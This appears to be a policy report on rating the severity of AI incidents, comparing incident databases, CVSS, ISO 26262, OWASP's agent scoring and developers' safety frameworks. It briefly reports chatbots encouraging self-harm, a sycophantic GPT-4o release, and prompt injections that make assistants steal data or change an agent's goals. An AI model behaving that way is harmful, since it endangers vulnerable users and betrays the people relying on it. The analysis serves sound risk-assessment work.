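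One person's searches can therefore change the statistics. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton saw reports of faked election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model uses three articles about the event to fill in details, including its severity. In mid-September 2026 the monitor's newest entry was a story about China's minister of state security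 warning that AI threatened national security.

| | Source of entries | What it counts | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Volunteers' submissions, which editors review | Alleged harms and near harms | About 1,600 (July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | News articles, which language models classify | Incidents and hazards | About 17,600 (September 2026) |
| MIT tracker | The AIID's entries | The same incidents, with ratings | 1,600 |

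The OECD's total is larger partly because it includes hazards and duplicates. Its monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months later may appear as a new event. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged both databases with a third collection, removed hazards and duplicates, and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of the incidents they could match to company filings, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

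### MIT's severity scale

MIT's scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The tracker originally gave each incident a rating for ten kinds of harm:

- physical harm, including death
- financial loss
- damaged property
- damaged infrastructure
- harm to the environment
- malicious or toxic content
- differential treatment, such as bias against a group
- violations of human or civil rights
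- harm to democracy
- loss of privacy

The harm categories in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity to future versions, so the tracker's team added the levels and criteria itself. The current version also adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse to the original ten categories. Before these additions, a chatbot that worsened someone's delusions without causing an injury had no obvious category.

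*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in two steps. The model first summarises the news reports and lists the harms. It then rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points.

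Errors of this size matter when someone searches only for severe cases. Suppose 100 of the 1,600 incidents should be rated 4 or 5 (an invented figure). If the model rates 20 of those below 4 and rates 30 of the other 1,500 at 4 or 5, the search returns 110 incidents. That total is close to the correct 100, but it includes 30 incidents that don't belong and leaves out 20 that do.

Ratings for different kinds of harm are not comparable either. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. A rating of 1 can mean either negligible harm or no reported harm of that kind.

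The scale rates the harm an incident caused, so the overdose that the nurse caught would probably get a 1 for physical harm. An older scale in the AI Incident Database counts an event as "severe" if a few people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were, so the same overdose would probably be severe. Neither rating would oblige the hospital or the developer to do anything.

### Two experts and ten incidents

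The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) checks how consistently people and language models apply the Initiative's classifications. It covers ten incidents, one from each of seven areas of risk and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports separately, following the same instructions as the language model and using no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a rating for each item.

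Before that discussion, their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement on the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable, was 0.56. By a common rule of thumb, 0.31 is "fair" and 0.56 is "moderate".

The statistic is called quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if they had given the same ratings in random order:

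kappa = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

Squaring makes large disagreements count much more than small ones. A gap of one level counts as 1, and a gap of three levels counts as 9. Here is an invented example with five incidents:

| Incident | Expert A | Expert B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
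| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | | 1.2 |

The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference over all 25 pairings of one of A's ratings with one of B's. That average is 1.76, so kappa is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 1.76, or 0.32. This is close to the MIT result of 0.31, though the experts in the example gave identical ratings to two of the five incidents, or 40%. A kappa of 0.31 therefore doesn't mean that the reviewers agreed 31% of the time.

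If Expert B had rated the last incident 3 instead of 2, kappa would have been 0.71. In a small sample, one changed rating can move agreement from "fair" to "substantial".

MIT's severity figure is less fragile than the example because it uses 100 pairs of ratings, ten for each of ten incidents, but the same two people gave all of them. The figure for EU risk level uses only ten pairs. The check shows that two informed readers with the same instructions can disagree substantially about severity, but it can't establish whether 0.31 is typical, whether severity is harder to judge than EU risk level, or which kinds of harm cause the most disagreement.

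#### How the language models compared

The team ran eight language models on the same incidents and compared their ratings with the reviewers' consensus. Several models scored at least 0.31 on severity with the original instructions. Four of the eight did worse than chance on EU risk level.

To fix this, the team had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, study the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figures on severity, EU risk level and the three other classifications in the check. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

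The MIT team concludes that language models can be about as accurate as expert reviewers, but this result is weaker than it sounds. The human standard was the reviewers' agreement with each other, which was only 0.31 for severity. The comparison also favoured the models, because they were compared with the reviewers' consensus. If one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 3, they may settle on 2. The reviewers are then two levels apart, but a model that answers 2 matches the consensus exactly. The team also tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. It plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

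### How severity is spread over kinds of harm

Patterns across many incidents might still be informative even if individual ratings are unreliable. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents for the original ten kinds of harm. Each incident had separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model inferred from the reports.

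Giudici and colleagues measured how unevenly incidents are divided among the five severity levels. Their method builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unevenly a country's income is divided. The Gini index turns the curve into a number, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has it all. Giudici and colleagues used a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the curve to several dimensions, to analyse direct, indirect and inferred harm together.

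They also calculated a simpler score for each kind of harm, which rises as more incidents receive high ratings. The table shows this score for direct harm next to their main concentration index.

| Kind of harm | Severity score (direct harm) | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
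| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.387 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.450 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite. Environmental harm is the most concentrated but has the lowest severity score, because nearly every incident is rated 1 for it. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident in an earlier version of the tracker was rated above 1 for direct environmental damage. If every incident had the same rating for all three types of environmental harm, the index would be 0.462, almost exactly the value in the table.

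Giudici and colleagues suggest that the most concentrated harms "may warrant closer examination", but they warn that concentration doesn't mean greater severity. The warning matters more, because a regulator that used the index to set priorities would start with the kind of harm for which the tracker has the least evidence.

The severity score is more useful, but it mixes how bad a harm is with how often it appears in the news. Physical harm scores low because most of the incidents injured nobody, even though some killed people.

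### Healthcare, energy and chatbots

The public data don't allow a sound comparison of severity across healthcare, energy and consumer chat. The filters the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists for its charts include the type of risk and the purpose of the AI, but not the sector. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), citing a CSET analysis, lists health and social work among the sectors that AI harms most often. It doesn't list energy, and the ranking doesn't measure how severe the harms were.

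The AIID's entries would be hard to sort by sector, as its latest roundup shows. Atherton divides the 148 new entries into ten groups, none of which is healthcare or energy. Eleven entries concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. An AI navigation system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery, and that entry is in the same group as robotaxis and delivery robots.

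Sorting all 1,600 entries by hand would mostly show which failures attract reporters. For example, a missing allergy in a doctor's note usually doesn't lead to the lawsuit and headlines that follow a teenager's death after months of conversations with a chatbot.

### Separating harm from exposure

A rising number of incidents can mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method called SORT to separate these explanations. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies four things:

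- Subject: who or what is at risk
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- Risk event: the harm to count
- Timeframe: the period to cover

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and checks which grew faster. If exposure rises while harm per use falls, the trend is "mitigating". If both rise, it is "escalating". If exposure falls while harm per use rises, it is "concentrating". If both fall, it is "receding". If the evidence is too weak, the trend is "unclassifiable".

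#### From 2 to 110,025

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method by asking how many of US users' conversations about suicide or self-harm, in 2024 and in 2025, involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them.

A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many cases each one represented. For 2024 it found two entries, both about individual suicides, and counted two cases. For 2025 it found 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

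Nearly all of this increase came from two entries. One reported OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other described an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. Mengesha and colleagues give no separate figures for the two, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from OpenAI's estimate. The other ten entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

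OpenAI's statistic is also unsuitable for this purpose because it estimates how many people talk to ChatGPT while at risk, not how many of them get a harmful answer. In SORT's terms, it describes the opportunity, but the language model classified it as harm.

The OECD's monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most were duplicates or general stories. After the researchers removed those, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

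#### Estimating the real trend

Since neither database could answer the question, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the numbers from other sources:

1. They used figures on ChatGPT's users and market share to estimate how many people in the US used chatbots each week. The number rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a conversation with signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT.
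3. They multiplied the number of conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests. They put this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
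| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By this estimate, total harm grew by two-thirds even though each conversation became safer. Mengesha and colleagues class the trend as mitigating, with a probability of about 59%, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for its tests. The downward trend in the share of bad responses is more believable, since the same bias affects both years. Even under the pessimistic assumption that 40% of the 2025 conversations were with rival chatbots that hadn't improved at all, the overall share of bad responses would have been 44%, still well below 60%. But the result depends heavily on figures that OpenAI chose to publish about its own product, and nobody outside the company can check them.

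Mandatory reports make trends much easier to classify. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars' mileage more than tripled, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They put the probability that this trend is mitigating at 91%, but they could not classify the trends for deepfake investment scams, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, or wrongful arrests due to facial recognition. For the scams, the AI Incident Database's entries for 2025 represented anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims.

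### One incident or a thousand?

The self-harm case shows that a single entry can stand for one death or for thousands of conversations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's unsolved questions whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count the harm one model causes across many deployments.

The AIID counts incidents inconsistently, as its recent entries show. It recorded one incident when Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and two when delivery robots from two companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. Both decisions are reasonable, but the total of three incidents is almost no guide to how many people were affected.

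The AIID can record similar events involving the same system as "variants" of one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise treat an ongoing episode, including later lawsuits, as a single incident.

The choice affects the severity rating as well as the count. Suppose a model update makes AI scribes in 1,000 hospitals leave out some allergies, and one patient in each hospital needs treatment for a reaction. The ratings below are invented and use a five-level scale.

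| Method | Incidents | Severity of each |
|---|---|---|
| Count each faulty update | 1 | 4 |
| Count each hospital | 1,000 | 2 |
| Count cases in the news | 3 | 2 |

A search for severe incidents would find this failure only with the first method. MIT's tracker rates individual incidents, and MIT says it does not capture harms that build up across many events. If the AIID recorded each hospital separately, the tracker could show hundreds of minor incidents and no severe ones.

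The best method depends on what the count is for. A developer that wants to fix faults should count the update once, because one repair would help all the hospitals. A health ministry that wants to know the damage should count the 1,000 patients. To find out whether scribes are becoming safer, researchers also need the number of consultations. One record could serve all three if it identified the underlying fault and model version, and separately listed the deployments, people harmed and total uses. News articles rarely contain all of this, but the developer and the hospitals could supply it together.

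### What never reaches the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a failure must pass before it appears in a public database. Several failures discussed earlier would not pass all six.

| What has to happen | A failure that would be lost |
|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | A doctor doesn't notice that a scribe left out an allergy |
| Someone recognises AI as a cause | A utility records a blackout as operator error |
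| A record survives | A scribe deletes the audio that would prove the mistake |
| Someone reports it | A hospital keeps a caught overdose to itself |
| The database finds the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the case |
| The case fits the database's definition | Many small harms build up without a distinct event |

The losses multiply. If half of all failures passed each stage (an invented figure), only one in 64 would reach the database.

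Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English and can make themselves heard. A chatbot's shocking answer can go viral within hours, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never make the news, because no single victim can see the pattern.

Around half of the incidents in MIT's tracker involve systems that generate images, voices or video. One likely reason is that people publish fakes where journalists can see them, whereas hospitals and utilities keep their records private. The small number of entries about hospitals and power grids is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe there.

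News attention also changes over time. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses the monitor's data as media coverage, sorted into 14 themes. This is sensible because it doesn't assume that coverage reflects how often AI does harm.

The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, using its common reporting framework. A nurse could then report an overdose that was caught in time, even if no newspaper had covered it. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

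## How software security and car safety divide the decision

Incident databases rate AI failures after the harm has made the news. Software companies and carmakers try to judge the danger earlier, and both industries split the judgement between the company that makes a component and the company that uses it.

### A base score and a local score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, maintains it. Scores run from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and below 4.0 is low.

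In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, the maker of the software usually sets the base score, which describes the flaw itself and assumes the reasonable worst case everywhere the software runs. An organisation that uses the software can then adjust the score for its own setting. FIRST divides the work this way because the maker usually knows most about the flaw, while the organisation using it knows what an attack would do to its own systems.

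Suppose a program stores reference values, and a flaw lets anyone on the internet change a few of them without logging in. The maker expects limited damage, so it rates the impact on data integrity as low. The attacker can't read secret data or shut the program down, so those impacts are zero. The base score adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for how much damage it does:

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

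impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412

base score = 3.887 + 1.412 = 5.299, which FIRST rounds up to 5.3

The four decimals in the first line mean the attacker can work over the internet, needs no special conditions, needs no account and doesn't have to trick anyone into clicking. The 0.22 is the weight for a low impact, and the weight for a high impact is 0.56.

A user can change the result to fit its own setting. It can multiply the weight on integrity by 0.5 if integrity matters little there, or by 1.5 if losing it could be catastrophic. It can also overrule the maker's rating of the impact or of how easy the attack is.

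| Setting | Importance of integrity | Impact on integrity | Sum before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's base score | Not adjusted | Low | 5.299 | 5.3 (medium) |
| Gardening app | Low | Low | 4.593 | 4.6 (medium) |
| Hospital that changes only the importance | High | Low | 6.006 | 6.1 (medium) |
| Control room where one false limit could black out a town | High | High | 9.280 | 9.3 (critical) |
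| The same control room, if attackers can't reach the program from outside its own network | High | High | 8.228 | 8.3 (high) |

NIST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*, a free web page, takes the same inputs. A company that repairs high and critical flaws within a week and leaves the rest for a month would treat the control room's flaw as urgent and the gardening app's as routine.

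The hospital's score shows a weakness in the scoring, because the flaw is still rated only medium even though the managers have declared that a loss of integrity could be catastrophic. To raise the score, they have to overrule the software's maker and rate the impact itself as high. They would be right to do so if one false dose could kill a patient, but they need to understand the flaw well enough to disagree with the maker.

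The control room's score of 9.3 also raises doubts about the maker's 5.3. If the base score is supposed to assume a reasonable worst case, a maker that knew about the control room should arguably have rated the impact as high from the start. The gap between the two scores therefore depends partly on how well the maker knows its customers.

CVSS leaves out the number of customers, financial losses and threats to life or property, which FIRST expects users to weigh separately. The flaw therefore scores 9.3 whether the control room serves a village or a capital. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, also warns against using the score alone to assess risk.

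### What version 4.0 changed

Specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long complained that CVSS scores could be misleading in their fields, as SecurityWeek reported when version 3.1 came out. Version 3.1 let industries add their own measures alongside the official ones, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) changed the system itself.

CVSS 4.0 separates harm to the flawed system from harm to whatever depends on it, and the second category includes human safety. The maker can also attach a safety warning to a flaw. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) lists this among several new supplementary measures, none of which changes the score. But a user can raise the impact on dependent systems to a special "safety" level, which counts toward the score. The maker can therefore warn that a flaw might injure someone, but a hospital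 using the product decides whether it could do so there.

The default has changed too. If the user makes no adjustments, version 3.1 assumes medium importance, while version 4.0 assumes high importance and an active attack. A user who does nothing now gets a more cautious score, and a user with an unimportant system has a reason to enter other values.

FIRST also introduced labels that show which information went into a score. "CVSS-B" is the base score alone, and "CVSS-BTE" adds current threats and the user's environment. The labels make it harder to pass off a maker's general estimate as an assessment of a particular hospital.

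### How people use the scores

Two people who rate the same flaw often disagree, as the two experts did when they rated AI incidents. The CVSS formula gives the same score for the same inputs, but people have to choose those inputs. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent ratings even for some of the most common types of flaw. When 59 of the users rated the same flaws again, 68% gave a different severity rating. These users work with CVSS in their jobs, and its definitions are far more detailed than those of most AI incident scales.

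There is little evidence on how often users make the adjustment, but it suggests that most don't. The security company Rapid7 (2023) wrote that only the base measures had been used in practice until then, because the optional ones take time and resources, but it gave no figures. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US government's vulnerability database supplies base scores and a calculator for the rest. It doesn't make the adjustment for users, because that would require knowing each user's setting.

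The workload is a large part of the problem. Microsoft's monthly fixes topped 1,400 in October 2026, according to iTnews' *Microsoft floats "risk cohorts" as patch load hits record size*. An analyst who spent ten minutes adjusting the score for each one would need 233 hours, or almost six working weeks, and the next month's fixes would arrive before the analyst finished. Few hospitals run every product that Microsoft fixes, but most also buy software from many other companies.

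The division of labour is weaker in practice than in the specification. Users who don't adjust the score rely on the maker's estimate to decide which flaws to fix first.

### Car parts built on assumptions

Carmakers buy many parts from suppliers that designed them without a particular car in mind. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Under the standard, the supplier makes assumptions about how dangerous a fault could be, writes them down and builds the part to match. The carmaker must then check that those assumptions hold for its car.

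The standard has four levels of danger, from A to D, and D requires the strictest design and testing. The carmaker works out the level for each hazard from three ratings:

- Severity, from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries that people may not survive
- Exposure, from 1 to 4, for how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous
- Controllability, from 1 if almost any driver could avoid the harm to 3 if many could not

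"Exposure" here refers to driving situations, not the number of cars on the road. The standard gives the level in a table, but adding the three ratings produces the same result. A sum of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

Suppose a supplier makes an electronic controller for small motors. It assumes that no fault will be worse than level B, and that the car will cut the motor's power within 100 milliseconds of a warning signal from the controller. Two carmakers want to buy it. (The ratings are invented.)

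| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's seat moves while the car is in motion | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |
| The steering wheel turns by itself | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

The first carmaker can use the controller for its seats if the rest of the car responds fast enough. If the car's power switch takes 300 milliseconds, the level matches but the other assumption fails, so the carmaker has to fit a faster switch or show that the delay is harmless.

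The second carmaker can't use the current controller for steering. It could ask the supplier for a level D version, buy a different part, or add a second, independent safeguard. The last option is possible because the standard allows two level B elements to meet a level D requirement together if no single fault can defeat both.

This procedure is stricter than CVSS because a carmaker that skips the check can't properly claim that its car meets the standard, while a software user who skips the adjustment still has a score to work with. As with the medical severity table, the check takes place before the product goes on sale rather than after someone has found a flaw.

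By contrast, OpenAI advises against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" but doesn't state what it assumed about the people who do use the model. If it followed the car standard, OpenAI might state that it assumes someone who heard the conversation will check the transcript, and that the recording will still exist if a dispute arises. A hospital whose scribe erased the audio would then know that it had broken an assumption.

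### OWASP's score for AI agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has tried to extend CVSS to AI agents. TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) describes version 0.5, a draft from July 2025, as adding factors such as autonomy, ethical impact and the importance of the agent's decisions. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

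In version 0.8, OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 score of a flaw and raises it according to what the agent can do. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten factors. These include whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions, how much its behaviour varies and whether it can modify itself. The formula is:

score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation

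uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (points ÷ 10) × threat

The threat value is 0.97 by default and 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The mitigation value is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an agent runs a city's water treatment. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds it false data, and the agent shuts off the water. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9 and the agent gets 7.5 points, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26. The total is 9.2, which raises the flaw's rating from medium to critical.

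The same formula shows how the score responds to better safeguards. The first row is OWASP's own result, and the others change its inputs.

| Water-treatment agent | Points | Mitigation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 7.5 | 1 | 9.2 (critical) |
| A person must approve every action | 6.5 | 1 | 8.9 (high) |
| The assessor also counts the approval as a partial safeguard | 6.5 | 0.83 | 7.3 (high) |
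| The assessor counts it as a strong safeguard | 6.5 | 0.67 | 5.9 (medium) |

Human approval could prevent the shutdown, yet by itself it lowers the score by only 0.3, because autonomy is one of ten equally weighted factors. Whether the assessor calls the safeguard "partial" or "strong" makes a much larger difference. The last score is also lower than the original 6.9, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor".

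The scale leaves little room to distinguish the most severe flaws. The uplift raises the CVSS scores of OWASP's ten worked examples from a range of 2.1 to 9.4 to a range of 7.1 to 10.0, and increases the number rated critical from three to seven. High scores are unsurprising because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed weak safeguards, but they give a utility little help in deciding which of seven critical flaws to fix first.

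OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It calls the 0.67 provisional and warns users not to average scores or read anything into the difference between 9.4 and 9.7. Yet the formula adds and multiplies numbers that OWASP says are only a ranking. OWASP's project team is also working on decision trees, which would lead an organisation to a decision through questions about its own situation.

OWASP's most useful advice is to restrict the agent when most of the score comes from the uplift, for example by giving it fewer tools or more supervision, instead of concentrating on the original flaw. This makes the deployer responsible for the remedy. The advice makes sense for an agent that an attacker can persuade to change its goals, since no patch reliably prevents this. It is less suitable in another of OWASP's examples, where missing logs raise the score from 5.3 to 8.3, because the obvious remedy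 is to repair the logs.

### Microsoft's two lists

Microsoft (2023) extended its severity scale to AI in August 2023 so that its engineers and outside researchers could agree on the impact of the flaws researchers report. In the version online in June 2026, Microsoft rates security flaws by what an attacker could achieve.

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a document or web page that the model then follows. It is rated critical if it can steal another user's data or act on that person's behalf without anyone clicking on anything. If the victim has to click, it is rated important, one level lower. An attack that reconstructs individual records from the training data is rated important if the records are confidential and low if they are public.

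This scale partly accounts for the setting. The same hidden instruction could be critical in an assistant that can read and send a company's email, but not in a chatbot that has no access to anyone's data. However, Microsoft is rating its own products, and its scale has no step for a hospital to adjust the result.

Microsoft puts harmful content on a separate list, which includes self-harm, incitement to violence and election falsehoods. Microsoft decides only whether a report of such content is in scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". The false information category covers only content created to deceive or manipulate the public. If a model tells a nurse to give 50 milligrams instead of 5, with no attacker involved, the error doesn't clearly fit any category. Microsoft says the list isn't exhaustive, so it could still investigate such an error.

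Microsoft may be wise not to score harmful content until it can do so consistently, but this leaves it with a detailed scale for a stolen document and none for a conversation that encourages a suicide. Intigriti, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, makes a similar division in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. It considers CVSS suitable for many security problems in AI, but argues that safety problems need a method specific to each customer.

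### Errors that no patch removes

CVSS assumes that a flaw exists until someone fixes it. An attacker can expect an attack on an easily exploited flaw to work every time, and a good patch stops it completely. A language model might give a wrong dose in one answer out of 100. Retraining could reduce this to one in 200, but nobody can say when the flaw is gone. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws are harder to classify, report and repair because they are probabilistic. OWASP's score includes variable behaviour as only one of the ten factors and doesn't measure how often the agent goes wrong.

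The car standard sets targets for failure rates, at least for hardware. At level D, it aims for less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours of operation. In the hypothetical control room, even after all the checks, people miss one of the model's errors every five months, or about every 3,650 hours. That is about 27,000 times the level D target rate.

For software, ISO 26262 sets no such rate. It relies on careful design and testing, on the theory that engineers can find and remove the causes of ordinary software failures. A language model is software, but its developers can often only measure its errors and make them rarer. Carmakers ran into a similar problem with cameras and other sensors that work as designed but still get a scene wrong. They now have a separate standard for it, ISO 21448, which has engineers search for situations where a system performs badly. This approach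 suits AI better than a list of flaws, although a car's sensors face a narrower range of situations than a chatbot that accepts any question.

### Uses that nobody listed

The motor controller does one job, so its supplier can write down its assumptions about how the controller will be used. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to make assumptions about uses as different as gardening, sedatives and power lines. If it assumed the worst case, nearly every error would count as potentially fatal, and the rating would be useless to the deployer. If it assumed that nobody would use the model where lives were at stake, the assumption would fail as soon as a hospital used the model to treat patients.

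A developer could instead publish assumptions for a short list of common uses. For drafting clinical notes, it might state the error rate in its tests, the languages it tested, and the assumption that the doctor will read each note the same day. A hospital could check those statements much as a carmaker checks the switching time. For any use not on the list, the hospital would know that the developer had assumed nothing and that all the testing was the hospital's job.

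Such statements would work best for organisations that buy a product for a defined purpose. They would do little for someone at home who asks a general chatbot about chest pain, because that person has no safety engineer to check whether the assumptions hold.

### When the part changes after the check

A carmaker can examine a supplier's redesigned part before installing it, and a hospital that runs software on its own computers can test a patch before installing it. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can change the model's behaviour for every user at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A hospital that relies on such a model may therefore be using a different one in May, even if it checked every assumption in March.

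An update that improves the model overall can still make it worse for a particular user. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 medical questions, 100 of them about doses for children. (The figures are invented.)

| Wrong answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Doses for children (100 questions) | 1 | 3 |
| Everything else (9,900 questions) | 99 | 77 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The developer sees a 20% improvement and releases the update. At a children's hospital, the same update may have tripled the error rate from 1% to 3%, but two extra mistakes in 100 questions could easily be chance. The hospital would need about 300 questions of its own to have a good chance of telling the two rates apart, and it would have to repeat the test after every update.

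Central updates also have the advantage of speed. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within about a day, while a carmaker may need months to recall a faulty part. Some developers let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, so a hospital can test the next one before switching. But the hospital also keeps the old version's faults for longer, and it has to finish its tests before the developer retires that version.

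## Who should set the thresholds

Developers, deployers and regulators could each set the thresholds. Each has an advantage over the other two, but also a weakness that makes it risky to let any one of them decide alone.

### Developers and their own limits

A developer that hears from many customers can notice a fault that would look like bad luck in any single hospital, and it can repair the model for every customer at once. It can also act without waiting for a law. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

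The obvious objection is that a developer rating its own product loses money if the rating is bad, and rarely sees what happens to the patient. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He proposes principles for legislation rather than relying on goodwill alone.

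Developers publish their limits in two kinds of document. One is the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model. For example, OpenAI bans certain high-stakes uses of the models on its servers. A usage policy doesn't commit the developer to repair or withdraw a model after a failure of a given severity.

Safety frameworks do set limits for the developer, but for a different kind of danger. Anthropic's website describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks". The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025, tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm, including help with biological and chemical weapons.

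OpenAI used to sort risks into four levels. It has dropped "low" and "medium" and now decides only whether a risk is "high" or "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company treats a risk as relevant only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A wrong dose of a sedative would probably not count as novel, because hospitals made dosing errors long before they used AI.

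These limits can change. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same update, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also has a separate framework for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

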